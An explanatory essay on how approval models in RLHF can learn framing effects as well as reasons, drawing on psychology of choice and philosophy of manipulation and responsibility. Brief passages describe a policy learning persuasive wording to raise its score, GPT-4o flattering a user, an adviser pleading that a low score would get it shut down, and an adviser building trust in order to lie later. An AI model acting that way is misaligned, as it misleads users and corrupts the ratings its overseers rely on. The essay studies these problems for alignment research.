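# Separating reason-responsive approval from framing-driven approval

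## Approval models and what can move a rating

An approval model predicts how favourably a person would judge something an AI system has written or done. Developers build such models because many qualities they want in an AI system, such as tact and helpfulness, are easy for people to recognise but hard to write down as a rule. They collect judgements from people, called raters, fit a model to those judgements, and train the AI system, called the policy, to produce outputs that the model scores highly. The most familiar approval model is the reward model used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common stage in building chatbots.

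Raters approve of answers for both good and poor reasons. A rater may like an answer because it is correct, and like it a little more because it opens warmly or runs long. A model trained on these ratings will learn both influences unless someone takes steps to separate them. Researchers have not settled which influences the model should learn or how to tell them apart, a problem that draws on philosophy, the psychology of choice and statistics.

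### From ratings to scores

Most raters compare rather than grade. The screen shows two responses to the same prompt, and the rater marks which is better and perhaps by how much. Developers commonly train on the ranking alone, according to Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the method. To turn many such choices into one number per response, they use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons. If responses A and B have scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the probability that a rater prefers A is

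$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

The formula depends only on the gap between the scores. If 75 of 100 raters prefer A, the formula gives the matching value of 0.75 when the gap is the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.10. The scores might then be 1.10 and 0, or 101.10 and 100.

The approval model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a number, so it can score responses no rater has seen. Training adjusts its parameters to reduce a loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the rater's actual choice. When 75 raters choose one response and 25 choose the other, the average loss is 0.69 if the two scores are equal and 0.80 if the more popular response scores 3 points higher. The loss is lowest, at 0.56, when the gap is 1.10. Training therefore reproduces how often raters chose each response, but the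 calculation doesn't include their reasons.

A rating can reflect only a few seconds of judgment. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) brought this method to modern deep learning in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They showed contractors pairs of video clips, one to two seconds long, of an agent playing Atari games or moving a simulated robot. The contractors took three to five seconds on the average comparison. To allow for mistakes, the researchers assumed a 10% chance that a rater answers at random. This assumption accounts for random errors, such as a slip of the finger, but not for an influence that pushes most raters the same way, which does not average out however many ratings the developers collect.

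*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) says in a chapter on preference learning that the score represents whatever aspects of a response the annotator happens to be using. Lambert lists several that developers would rather not have influence ratings. The opening words, length, formatting, and agreement with what the user already believes can all sway a preference disproportionately. Outside the response itself, the visual display of the options affects choices, preferences can shift over a long run of comparisons, and users may think a model is less intelligent if it replies too fast. The full procedure behind a rating (question, display, order, time, aids and answer options) is its elicitation protocol, and changing any part of it can change the data.

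### Training the policy on the scores

Once the approval model exists, the policy writes responses, the model scores them, and a learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more probable. In symbols, the algorithm looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{KL}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{ref}\right)$$

where $r(x,y)$ is the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$. The second term is a penalty that grows as the policy drifts from $\pi_{ref}$, the model it started as, and $\beta$ sets how heavily the penalty counts.

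The penalty exists because the score is only a stand-in for what developers want, and a policy under strong pressure to raise it will eventually do so in ways nobody wanted. Lambert describes an early check for this at Anthropic, in which researchers split a set of comparisons in half, fitted one approval model to each half, and trained a policy to score well on the first model. After about 150,000 training samples, further gains in the first model's score no longer appeared in the second's. The check is good at catching the quirks of one fitted model, but it would miss a bias common to all the raters, because both halves of the data contain it and both models would learn it.

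Training also multiplies a bias, because a rater who falls for flattery produces one bad label, while a policy rewarded for flattery may use it on every user. Something close to this happened in April 2025 after an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o, when a user reported feeling like a god and a prophet and the system answered with admiration. According to Lambert, preference data that gives too much weight to being supportive can reinforce such behaviour. AI systems now supply much of the feedback that people once gave, though he reports that leading laboratories still guard their human preference data as a competitive advantage.

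### Approval after reflection

Paul Christiano, first author of the Atari experiment, had proposed a more demanding idea of approval three years earlier, in 2014 (Oesterheld, 2019). His essay, available as Arbital's *Approval directed agents*, describes a human overseer, Hugh, and an artificial agent, Arthur. For each action open to him, Arthur estimates the rating Hugh would give it "if he considered it at length", and takes the action with the highest expected rating. Arthur thus chooses by how he expects Hugh to judge the action itself, whereas a goal-directed agent would choose the action it expects to bring about some outcome.

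Hugh need not actually rate anything. In the simplest version of the proposal, Arthur asks a question-answering system what Hugh would say if he understood the situation and had a few hours to decide. Because this gives Hugh a few hours rather than three to five seconds, the definition already excludes some of what affects real ratings, most obviously haste.

Christiano also separates reported approval from real approval. Hugh might rate an action highly because he misunderstands it, and an agent that maximised his ratings could go looking for such actions. Christiano proposes that Arthur also choose his internal steps by approval, and discusses the worry that this leads to an infinite regress. Hugh would not approve of a search for his blind spots, so Arthur would not carry one out. Actions that earn only reported approval do not, in Christiano's phrase, lead to "approval for approved reasons".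 This is the right target, but the essay doesn't list the approved reasons or give a test for them.

More thinking does not solve the problem by itself. Christiano prefers that Hugh have something like a few hours at a desk under normal conditions, because very long reflection might change Hugh's priorities or convince him that he lives in a simulation. That is sensible, but it still requires someone to choose which influences on Hugh are legitimate. The same choice arises in newer training methods. In *MONA* (2025), the agent's reward for each action includes an overseer's estimate of how far that action improves the agent's future prospects, so whatever sways the estimate also affects the reward.

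### Frames

Psychologists have closely studied how framing affects people's choices. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked students to choose between two programmes against an imagined disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One group of 152 read that the first programme would save 200 people, while the second had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving none. In this group, 72% chose the first programme and 28% chose the second. Another group of 155 read about the same programmes described in terms of deaths. They read that 400 people would die under the first, while the second had a one-third chance of no deaths and a two-thirds chance of 600. In this group, 22% chose the first programme and 78% chose the second.

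Saving 200 out of 600 people leaves 400 dead, so the authors treat the two problems as identical. They attribute the reversal to people's general tendency to avoid risk when they think about gains and seek it when they think about losses. They found the same reversal among university faculty and physicians. Each student answered only one version, so the reversal is a difference between groups, and the percentages do not identify which individuals would have changed their minds.

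Tversky and Kahneman used "decision frame" to mean the decision-maker's own conception of the options and outcomes, which depends partly on the wording of the problem and partly on the person's norms and habits. For approval models, it is more useful to define a frame as only the external part, a way of presenting an option or a question that leaves the option itself unchanged. A framing effect is then a change in judgement caused by a change of frame. Tversky and Kahneman compare frames to viewpoints on a landscape, where walking round two mountains should not change which one looks taller.

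### One rating of one operation

Suppose an AI adviser recommends an operation to a patient with lung cancer, and a rater scores the recommendation. The adviser can write that 90 of 100 patients survive the operation, or that 10 of 100 die. The rater gives the first version 8 out of 10 but would have given the second 6.

The example has a real source. Tversky and Kahneman, in *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*, a report from 1986, describe a study by Barbara McNeil and colleagues in which people chose between surgery and radiation therapy for lung cancer. Some read the figures as survival and others as mortality. In terms of survival, they were:

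| Of 100 patients | Live through treatment | Alive after one year | Alive after five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgery | 90 | 68 | 34 |
| Radiation | 100 | 77 | 22 |

Among those who read about survival, 18% chose radiation, compared with 44% of those who read about deaths. The wording affected experienced physicians at least as much as clinic patients, so lack of medical knowledge is a poor explanation. If everyone else favoured surgery, its Bradley-Terry score exceeds radiation's by 1.52 in the survival frame and by 0.24 in the mortality frame. The change of wording therefore reduces surgery's lead by 1.28, which is more than the gap between A and B when three in four raters prefer A.

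Of everything that moved this rating, what should the model learn?

An approval model should account for everything that moves a rating, including wording, if the aim is to forecast how patients will react to a leaflet, because leaving out a known influence makes its predictions worse. The same model causes problems when its score becomes a target. Suppose a developer uses it to choose between two drafts, one recommending the better operation and describing outcomes as deaths, the other recommending a slightly worse operation and describing outcomes as survival. If the better operation adds one point to the rating and the survival wording adds two, the model picks the worse operation. A policy in training can raise its score in the same way, by learning which wording makes its recommended treatment sound better, with no gain to the patient.

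The usual measures of quality will not reveal the problem. With the two frames equally common in the lung cancer data, a model that uses the frame can reach an average loss of 0.58, while one that ignores it can reach 0.62 at best. The model that has learned the framing effect therefore looks better on new ratings from the same protocol.

The opposite approach, learning only from the facts each response states, also fails. Suppose an adviser writes only that 90 of 100 patients survive the operation, leaving out that 34 are alive after five years and that radiation kills nobody at the outset. A careful rater would rightly mark the recommendation down for the omission, though the reason for the lower score is in none of the stated facts. The rule also ignores merits of the wording, such as clarity or gentleness towards a frightened patient. An adviser's choice of words can also be evidence,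 if it hints at how good the adviser thinks the odds are.

The rule does not produce a rating even with every fact in place. Tversky and Kahneman observe that choices would no longer vary with the frame if people converted every description into one standard form, such as survival rates. But about 18% favour radiation if the standard form is survival, and about 44% do if it is mortality. The figures in the table do not determine which form to use. Radiation is ahead after one year and surgery after five, so a patient has to weigh an early risk against a later gain, and the frame seems to disturb this weighing.

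The model has to distinguish between kinds of influence, and sorting sentences into facts and wording does not do this. A reason is a feature of the option, or evidence about it, that bears on whether the option merits approval. Approval is reason-responsive if the process that produces it would respond in fitting ways to changes in the reasons. It is framing-driven if it would disappear or reverse under another frame while the reasons stayed the same. Philosophers make a similar distinction when they describe manipulation as influence that bypasses a person's reasoning.

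A single rating can reflect both reasons and framing. The rater's 8 might drop to 3 if 40 patients in 100 died, which is a fitting response to a reason. It also drops to 6 when the adviser writes about deaths instead of survivors, which is an effect of framing. Contamination is the part of a recorded rating that the model should not learn to reproduce. We can't assume that the contamination here is two points, because the mortality version is also a frame and the 6 may not be the rater's real opinion.

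## Manipulation as influence that bypasses reason

Suppose the AI adviser describes the operation by how many patients survive because that wording gets higher ratings. A rater who found this out might complain of manipulation. Philosophers usually distinguish manipulation from coercion, which compels a person, and from rational persuasion, which offers reasons to weigh. Many describe manipulation as influence that bypasses the target's reasoning. If that description were exact, developers could clean feedback by removing from each rating whatever came from influence that bypassed the rater's reasoning.

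The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) tests the idea with an example. Irving wants Tonya to do one thing, but she plans to do another, and giving her reasons hasn't changed her mind. He might now exaggerate the advantages of his option, make her feel guilty, nag her, threaten to sulk, charm her, or make her doubt her own judgement. People commonly call tactics like these manipulation, so a good definition should cover most of them.

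### What bypassing could mean

An influence literally bypasses reason if it changes what someone does without any input from deliberation. The usual example is a subliminal message that makes viewers want a Coke without noticing the message. (Real subliminal advertising probably doesn't work like this.) Philosophers have invented more drastic cases. Gorin (2014), in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, describes one by Alfred Mele in which a dean hires psychologists to brainwash an academic into working harder.

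None of Irving's tactics bypasses Tonya's reason. She thinks about the guilt or the sulking, and then she decides. Gorin's counterexample is a candidate who privately doubts that God exists but quotes Scripture to win over religious voters. The candidate's plan depends on the voters' reasoning, because they have to infer that he is like them and treat that as a reason to vote for him.

If "bypasses reason" is taken literally, neither of our rater's scores for the operation is contaminated. The rater reads, understands and weighs the figure both times, giving an 8 after the survival wording and a 6 after the mortality wording. Only something like a hidden flash on the rating screen would bypass reason in this sense.

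A more useful version says that manipulation gets around *conscious* reasoning. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define it as hidden influence, which people are not aware of and could not easily become aware of. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, this suits framing effects well. A rater who gives the operation an 8 normally doesn't know that they would have given it a 6 under the other wording. Both scores are therefore contaminated by hidden influence, at least until someone points out the wording.

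That qualification causes trouble because a person can notice an influence and still give way to it. If a warning about frames left the score at 8, the influence would no longer be hidden, so the definition would class the rating as clean even though it still included the extra points. Nagging and guilt trips raise the same problem. In *Online manipulation*, a survey of the field, Jongepier and Klenk (2022) observe that we can know someone is trying to make us feel guilty, feel guilty anyway, and act on it. A possible reply they mention, that such open pressure is really coercion, would imply that a child who nags for an ice cream is coercing his parents, which is hard to believe. Other philosophers say that only the manipulator's intention has to be hidden, but a teenager nagging for a new phone hides neither the nagging nor the aim.

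Bypassing could also mean that something other than a reason enters the deliberation and tips the result. Joseph Raz's claim that manipulation "perverts the way that person reaches decisions" can be read this way. On this reading, it doesn't matter what the rater noticed. If the choice of words carries no information of its own, "90 of 100 survive" and "10 of 100 die" give the same grounds for approval. If a rater scores them differently, no reason explains the gap, so both scores are open to suspicion.

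Defining manipulation as influence that bypasses reason condemns too much. Graphic warnings about smoking can move people without telling them anything new, and few would call them manipulative. People dress up for interviews to make an impression, though a smart suit is poor evidence of what they are like from day to day. Applied to ratings, the definition would penalize gentleness. Suppose a rater adds a point because the adviser breaks bad news kindly to a frightened patient. The rater may have judged that kindness is a merit in such an answer, or may simply have found the answer soothing to read. A rule against non-rational influence can't separate these two cases, because kind wording affects the rater's feelings in both.

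### The dilemma for bypassing

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy turns these difficulties into an argument against defining manipulation as bypassing. Its steps are as follows.

1. To use the definition, we have to say what an influence must do in order to bypass reason.
2. Suppose it must leave deliberation out altogether. Guilt trips, nagging and exaggeration do not do this, yet they are manipulation, so the definition is too narrow.
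3. Suppose instead that any non-rational influence bypasses reason. Smoking warnings, interview suits and appeals to imagine yourself in another person's place now count as manipulation. They seem harmless, so the definition is too broad.
4. Suppose we repair this by allowing that some appeals to emotion are rational. The harmless cases drop out, but we now have to say which appeals to emotion are manipulative, and that is close to the question we began with.

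We could accept the broad definition and treat "manipulation" as a neutral word, so that dressing up is an innocent kind of manipulation. But we would still need to know what separates the innocent kind from the rest. The hidden-influence version avoids this dilemma because it is neither so narrow nor so broad, but nagging and guilt trips still count against it. The argument shows that the obvious definitions of bypassing fail, but not that every definition must.

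The fourth step matters most for ratings. Noggle (2021), in *Manipulation in Politics*, discusses the Daisy advertisement from the 1964 American election, which is often cited as a model of manipulation. In it, a small child counts flowers just before a nuclear explosion, and a voice insinuates that Barry Goldwater would be likely to start a nuclear war. Whether the viewers' fear was out of place depends partly on how likely Goldwater was to start a war, and we can't settle that by examining their feelings. Similarly, a rater may feel the same alarm because 40 patients in 100 would die or because the word "die" appears in a sentence about 10 in 100. To say that the alarm distorts only the second rating, we must already have a view about how much alarm the facts justify.

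### Trickery

In a rival family of theories, the target does reason, but the manipulator tricks them into reasoning badly. Noggle (1996) gives the best-known version in *Manipulative Actions*, where the manipulator adjusts three levers: belief, desire and emotion. Each has ideals. Beliefs should be true, and we should attend to the relevant ones. Desires should agree with what we think we have most reason to do. Emotions should fit the situation and draw attention to what is important in it. On this view, a person acts manipulatively when they try to make someone fall short of these ideals.

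The ideals of attention let the theory cover people who mislead without lying. In one of Noggle's examples, Hansel and Gretel have agreed to take turns choosing where to eat, and it is Gretel's turn. Hansel sulks to make his preference count for more than it should. Gretel already knows what he wants, so he isn't trying to give her a false belief.

The survival wording could do something similar. It states nothing false, but it may draw the rater's attention towards the 90 who survive and away from the 10 who die. If it does so too strongly, the rating of 8 is contaminated. If the mortality wording draws too much attention to the deaths, the rating of 6 is contaminated. Quite possibly both are. To tell which ratings are contaminated, we would need to know how much attention 10 deaths in 100 deserve. Noggle admits that we have no procedure for deciding what is relevant, and remarks that the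 same lack has long troubled researchers in artificial intelligence.

Noggle's theory gives a clearer answer about omissions. He counts it as manipulation when a charity scam fails to mention that most donations go to salaries and other overheads. An adviser that deliberately left out the five-year survival figure would be doing much the same, and a high score from a rater who missed the omission would be contaminated.

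Other trickery theories count different ratings as manipulated. Claudia Mills says that a manipulator knowingly offers bad reasons disguised as good ones. A survival rate of 90 patients in 100 is a good reason to think better of an operation, so on her view the rating of 8 may well not be manipulated. It would be if the adviser knowingly presented the 90 survivors as proof that surgery is the safer treatment at the outset, since all 100 radiation patients survive their treatment. Anne Barnhill adds that manipulated people typically fall short of the ideals in ways that are against their own interests. This condition makes sense for a patient choosing a treatment, but it would exclude most distorted ratings, because a paid rater has little personal stake in whether a stranger has surgery.

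### Pressure

Trickery theories have trouble with nagging, peer pressure and emotional blackmail, which can work without fooling anyone. Other philosophers therefore describe manipulation as pressure that falls short of coercion. In an example from Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King, a doctor makes it clear that he or she will be upset if the patient refuses a drug. The patient isn't convinced that the drug is the best choice, but takes it to stay on good terms with the doctor.

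On this account neither the 8 nor the 6 is contaminated, because neither wording makes the rater worse off for disagreeing. A rating would be contaminated if, for example, the adviser ended its recommendation with a plea that a low score would get it shut down, or if the rater expected to lose work for disagreeing with colleagues. Such pressure gives the rater a reason to enter a high number, and Jongepier and Klenk point out that it works precisely because people respond to reasons. But it gives the rater no reason to think better of the operation, which is the kind of reason that matters for approval.

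The pressure theory therefore does not cover framing. This is a weaker objection than it sounds, since most of the theory's defenders claim only that pressure is one form of manipulation. Noggle has since tried to unite pressure with trickery by treating both as ways of inducing a mistake. Someone who gives in to pressure against his better judgement makes a mistake too, even if all his beliefs are true. For example, a rater might think the operation deserves 6 but enter 8 to escape the adviser's pleading. The recorded number then differs from what the rater thinks, whereas a frame can change what the rater thinks.

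### Influence that does not track reasons

Defenders of the bypassing view can also weaken their claim and say that manipulation either bypasses reasoning or damages it. Gorin argues against this version by considering several meanings of "damage".

Manipulators may stir up states of mind that get in the way of clear thinking, as when officials frighten the public before proposing a security law, but an example from Gorin suggests that they don't have to. A doctor has already decided not to give a ninety-year-old patient the expensive treatment she insists on. Instead of telling her that 90% of patients survive it, he tells her, just as truthfully, that 10% do not, and she turns it down. Gorin says that the doctor has manipulated her, though he only exploited a bias she already had and did not stir up any new state of mind.

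The view that reasoning is damaged whenever something stops it from serving the person's own ends explains only some of the cases. It fits the ninety-year-old, who wanted every chance of a longer life. But Gorin also counts it as manipulation when a doctor uses the same framing effect to help a severely depressed patient make the choice that she herself, on reflection, thinks right. The frame helps her make that choice when her reasoning is too impaired to get her there. Gorin doesn't think this manipulation is wrong.

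In the widest sense, reasoning is damaged when it fails to lead people to what they really have reason to do. Gorin replies with the example of a schemer who plans to tell a friend an outrageous lie in two months. Until then, he gives the friend sensible advice and sound arguments to win his trust, but he has to leave the country before he can tell the lie. The friend reasoned well and had good grounds for every conclusion, yet Gorin still thinks the schemer was manipulating the friend throughout. Some readers will say the schemer was only preparing to manipulate him.

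In later work quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Gorin proposed that manipulation is influence that "deliberately fails to track reasons". The schemer gives good arguments because they work, and would give bad ones if those worked better. By this test, the 8 is contaminated if the adviser chose the survival wording for its effect on the score and would have chosen it however dangerous the operation was. The 6 is contaminated if the adviser wrote about deaths only to put people off. The same number from the same rater would be clean if the adviser had picked either wording because it made the risks easiest to understand, so the test is sensible for judging advisers but awkward for sorting ratings.

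Massimo Renzo's version pays more attention to the person being influenced. He says a manipulator intentionally interferes with someone's efforts to respond to reasons, so that the person either does the wrong thing or does the right thing for the wrong reason. The second possibility matters for approval models. Suppose the operation deserves an 8, but the rater gives it an 8 only because the survival wording added two points. On Renzo's account, the rater was still manipulated if the adviser meant to interfere. A model trained on many such ratings could still learn to reward the wording, even though the ratings are correct.

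These accounts seem closer to the truth than the bypassing account, but they leave open which reasons manipulation stops people from tracking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises this question because philosophers distinguish objective reasons from subjective ones and moral reasons from prudential ones, among others. A lung cancer patient who dreads an early death and one who hopes to see a child grow up may have reasons to choose differently between surgery and radiation. Until we settle whose reasons the rating should follow, we can't say how far the wording has distorted it.

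### Contamination without a manipulator

After so many counterexamples, some philosophers, including Felicia Ackerman and Shlomo Cohen, have concluded that no set of necessary and sufficient conditions will define manipulation. Barnhill suggests that for many practical purposes we don't need a definition, because we can identify the feature of an influence that prompts the complaint and ask whether that kind of influence is a problem. People who clean feedback can do the same, and they can set aside features such as the manipulator's intention.

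Most of the accounts above depend on intention. According to Jongepier and Klenk, philosophers almost always hold that a manipulator must at least be capable of forming intentions, and some require a specific one, such as Noggle's attempt to make someone fall short of an ideal. Marcia Baron illustrates the point by noting how odd it would sound to apologise for having manipulated someone and add that you never realised you were doing it. Even Baron's own fairly weak requirement still includes an aim. A manipulator must aim to get someone to do what he wants and be reckless about how he does it, though he may be unaware of having that aim.

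Often a distorted rating has no manipulator behind it. The adviser might write about deaths because the hospital's records happen to list deaths, and the rater might give a 6 when a different database would have led to an 8. Neither the hospital nor the developer was trying to influence the score.

A trained policy is a harder case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a hypothetical algorithm that tries variations of a website and keeps those that make people buy more or stay longer. It could easily settle on features that we would call manipulative if a person had chosen them. Some philosophers say that the algorithm manipulates people in a looser sense, and others trace the manipulation back to a careless designer. Michael Klenk proposes that manipulation is a kind of negligence, in which the manipulator chooses a method because it is effective and not because it reveals reasons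 to the other person. A policy that settles on the survival wording because it raises the score fits this description quite well, if a policy can be negligent.

Approval models do not require an answer to that question. Klenk (2022), in *Manipulation, injustice, and technology*, distinguishes what a manipulator does from what happens to the victim, and holds that people's behaviour is manipulated only when an injustice explains it. He illustrates this with Shakespeare's Othello, whom Iago tricks into believing that his wife is unfaithful. Klenk says that if Othello had picked up the same false belief from a bad dream, the result would have been tragic, but his behaviour would not have been manipulated.

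An approval model can learn how a wording affects ratings whether the wording came from a scheming adviser, a careless developer or an old database, because intentions are not an input to training. A policy in training can then exploit an accidental pattern as readily as a deliberate one. Contamination is therefore a broader category than manipulation, since it includes unintended distortions.

Conversely, manipulation may leave approval ratings uncontaminated. Suppose an adviser gives accurate, well-argued recommendations for months, only so that people will trust it when it later lies. If Gorin is right about the schemer, this adviser manipulates its raters from the start. Its motives are an excellent reason not to deploy it. But if the raters approved of the early recommendations because they were good, those ratings contain nothing that an approval model should avoid learning. To find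 contamination, we have to look at how the rater's judgement would respond to changes in the reasons and the wording. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility is closer to this subject than any theory of manipulation is.

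## What it means for an approval to respond to reasons

In *Responsibility and Control* (1998), John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza ask what control people must have over their actions to be morally responsible for them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility*, they contrast ordinary agents with people under hypnosis or in the grip of an irresistible urge, whose "behavior would be the same, no matter what reasons there were". A responsible person acts from a process that could have led to a different action if the reasons had been different.

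We can apply the same idea to approval without bringing in blame. A rater's score of 8 for the lung operation is better evidence of the operation's merits if the rater, judging in the same way, would have given it a 3 had 40 in 100 patients died.

### The process behind a rating

A single rating doesn't show what the rater would have done in other circumstances. Two raters might both enter an 8, one after comparing surgery with radiation at every stage and the other out of habit. Fischer and Ravizza therefore apply their test to the process that leads to an action, which they call the "mechanism".

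Fischer and Ravizza ask whether the process behind an action responds to reasons, rather than whether the whole person does, because people can act for their own reasons even when something would have stopped them from doing otherwise. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Frank Zappa is playing the banjo because he wants to, and a demon named Jerry Garcia is secretly ready to make him continue if he shows any sign of stopping. Zappa would normally put the banjo down if Jimi Hendrix asked him to play the guitar, but with the demon there he would keep playing. The demon never has to act, and Zappa plays for his own reasons. Fischer and Ravizza hold fixed the process actually at work, imagine the demon gone, and ask what that process would have led to if Hendrix had asked. Zappa would have picked up the guitar, so the process responds to reasons even though Zappa, with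 the demon waiting, does not.

### Recognising reasons and acting on them

Responsiveness to reasons combines receptivity, the ability to recognise reasons, with reactivity, the ability to turn recognised reasons into choices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compatibilism* illustrates the difference with Matilda, who is enjoying a waltz when she hears that her mother has been badly injured. She might admit that she ought to stop and help but keep dancing anyway. She would then be receptive to the reason without reacting to it. Similarly, a rater may see that an operation is too dangerous to deserve an 8 but still give it one because he dislikes giving low marks.

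Fischer and Ravizza distinguish three strengths of responsiveness:

- Under strong responsiveness, the person would recognise and act on every sufficient reason to do otherwise. This is too strict, because ordinary wrongdoers ignore such reasons and are still responsible.
- Under weak responsiveness, the person would act on at least one such reason. This is too lax, because it includes someone who would refuse a basketball ticket at $1,000 but buy it at $2,000.
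- Moderate responsiveness, the version they adopt, demands more of receptivity than of reactivity.

Todd and Tognazzini (2008), in *A Problem for Guidance Control*, set out the moderate version. The person must be able to recognise sufficient reasons to do otherwise in a range of possible situations, and those situations must form an understandable pattern. Someone who can see that $5 million is too much for a concert ticket, but not that $6 million is, would fail. Some of the reasons must be moral. Reactivity requires only one possible situation in which the person recognises a sufficient reason to act differently and does so for that reason. Fischer and Ravizza require only one because they think reactivity is "all of a piece", so a process that can react to one reason can react to any.

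Many critics reject that claim. Alfred Mele describes Fred, whose agoraphobia has kept him indoors for ten years but who would leave if the house caught fire. The theory counts Fred as responsible for staying in. In *The Free Will Revolution (Continued)*, Fischer (2006) is unsure what to say about Fred but is willing to strengthen the requirement, so that reacting to something as extreme as a fire might not be enough.

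Approval models need the stronger requirement because they learn from what raters actually do over many cases, whereas blame may depend on what a person was able to do. Suppose a rater gives every operation an 8 unless all the patients die. He can react to reasons, but his scores give almost no information about any operation a hospital would consider. A useful rater's scores should fall as deaths rise from 10 to 20 to 40 per 100 patients, if nothing else changes.

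The receptivity condition also needs strengthening. Todd and Tognazzini imagine Tony, who slaps you to amuse his friend. Tony can see that Jessica's pain, or anyone else's, is a reason not to slap that person, but he cannot see that your pain is a reason not to slap you. His receptivity still seems regular enough for Fischer and Ravizza, who do not require it to be perfect. Their theory therefore implies that he is responsible for ignoring a reason he could not recognise. If they reply that his pattern is too strange to be understandable, then he is not responsible for slapping Jessica either, even though he can recognise the reason not to.

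Todd and Tognazzini consider three repairs. The first is to claim that anyone who can recognise one reason can recognise them all, but people seem to have local blind spots. The second is to claim only that anyone who can recognise one reason of a given type can recognise all reasons of that type, but Tony might be blind to a whole type, such as everyone's pain. They prefer the third, which requires that the person be able to recognise the reason actually present.

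With these changes, we can define reason-responsive approval in full. An approval is reason-responsive if the process that produced it meets four conditions:

1. If the reasons bearing on the option changed, the rater would recognise the changes in an understandable pattern.
2. The rater can recognise the reasons actually present, in the form in which they appear.
3. The rater would normally turn a recognised change into a fitting change of approval.
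4. The process is the rater's own.

The rater's score of 8 for the lung operation can meet all four conditions and still be framing-driven if the score of 6 under the mortality wording is too low to count as approval.

### A good reason with a frame in reserve

Suppose a different rater approves of the operation after studying the figures, but the survival wording would have won her approval even if the figures had been bad. Her rating is overdetermined, because either the reasons or the frame would have been enough. Her scores would be:

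| | Survival wording | Mortality wording |
|---|---|---|
| 10 in 100 die | 8 | 8 |
| 40 in 100 die | 8 | 3 |

If we changed only the death rate and kept the survival wording, we would conclude that she ignores reasons. That conclusion would be wrong if the wording, like Zappa's demon, played no part in her original score of 8. To test her reasoning, we have to remove the survival wording and then change the death rate. Her score then drops from 8 to 3, so her reasoning responds to reasons, and the original 8 was reason-responsive.

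This answer assumes that her reasoning produced the 8. Suppose instead that the wording did, and that she would have worked through the figures only if the wording had left her unmoved. Heering (2020), in *Actual Control*, describes a similar case. Daniele becomes blindly jealous whenever his partner smiles and tilts their head, and in that state he always decides to stay. He still has the capacity to weigh reasons for and against leaving, but he isn't exercising it. Heering concludes that responding to reasons depends on what actually explains an action, not on what would happen in other possible situations.

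Heering seems right about individual ratings, but no experiment on the ratings could apply his distinction here, because a rater persuaded by reasoning and one swayed by the wording would produce the same four scores in the table. This matters less for an approval model than for praise, since the model would learn the same thing from either rater.

### Constant approval and blind spots

If a rater gives everything an 8, his approval doesn't respond to reasons, even when 8 is the right rating. His approval isn't framing-driven either, because no change of wording would alter it, so a developer who checked only for framing effects would think him an ideal rater. But a record of only 8s doesn't prove that a rater is unresponsive, because she may have seen only good recommendations and would have given a bad one a 3.

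Other raters respond to reasons under only one frame. Suppose a rater lowers his score as the number of survivors falls, but gives every operation a 2 when he reads about deaths, whether 10 patients die or 40. Like Tony, he has a local blind spot. Only his scores in the survival wording can satisfy the definition, because he can't recognise the reasons when they are presented as deaths. Without the second condition, we would have to accept or reject all his scores together, which is the problem Todd and Tognazzini found in Tony's case.

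Even the scores that pass are framing-driven, since an 8 in the survival wording would become a 2 in the death wording. The differences between his survival scores are still useful because they show which operations he thinks are better. The level of those scores is much less trustworthy, and a comparison between one operation described in terms of survivors and another in terms of deaths would mostly reflect the wording.

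### Implanted standards and ownership

Suppose a hypnotist makes a rater care far more about survival after five years than about the risk of dying in treatment. Many patients share this priority, so it is not unreasonable in itself. The next day she studies the figures and prefers surgery to radiation because more surgery patients are alive after five years. She would change her mind if the figures were reversed. She meets the first three conditions, but a natural objection is that the standards behind her approval are not really hers.

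Mele gives a similar example of two women, Ann and Beth, in which overnight brainwashing makes Beth psychologically almost identical to Ann. Fischer and Ravizza think a person's history matters as well as her present psychology, so we need not judge the two women alike. A person must come to own the process behind her actions by taking responsibility for it, which usually happens gradually as she grows up. Fischer says that to take responsibility, she must see that her choices affect the world, accept that she is a fair target for attitudes such as resentment and gratitude, and base this view of herself appropriately on the evidence. Beth has not done this with her new values, and neither has the hypnotised rater. The fourth condition therefore excludes the rater's approval even though she reasons well.

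Andrew Eshleman objects that the ownership condition would let people escape responsibility simply by failing to see themselves as responsible. Mele gives the example of Phil, a normal adult who has come to believe that he isn't a fair target for blame. Fischer is willing to drop the requirement that people see themselves as fair targets for blame. Approval models can also do without it, since a rater's opinion about whether she deserves blame has no bearing on the quality of an operation.

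A more serious objection is that a manipulator could implant the sense of ownership along with the values. *Responses to John Martin Fischer and Dana Nelkin* describes Fischer's reply, which distinguishes direct, immediate manipulation from a design fixed at the start of someone's life. Fischer says that only direct manipulation removes responsibility, and he uses the ownership condition to explain why. But Harry Frankfurt thinks history is irrelevant to responsibility. In a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argues that a person is responsible for choices that come from a new character even if a manipulator gave it to her, since circumstances beyond our control shape all of us.

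In *Manipulation*, Todd (2013) calls Frankfurt's kind of answer a "hard-line" reply, because it accepts that the manipulated person is responsible. A "soft-line" reply looks for a difference between that person and an ordinary one. Todd asks why it should matter whether someone arranged the causes of an action or they arose by chance.

Developers often give raters standards in written guidelines. Careful use of those guidelines is not contamination if the model is meant to predict judgements under them, but it may be if the model is meant to predict what the raters themselves would approve of. Knowing how a rater acquired a standard is therefore not enough to determine whether her rating is contaminated.

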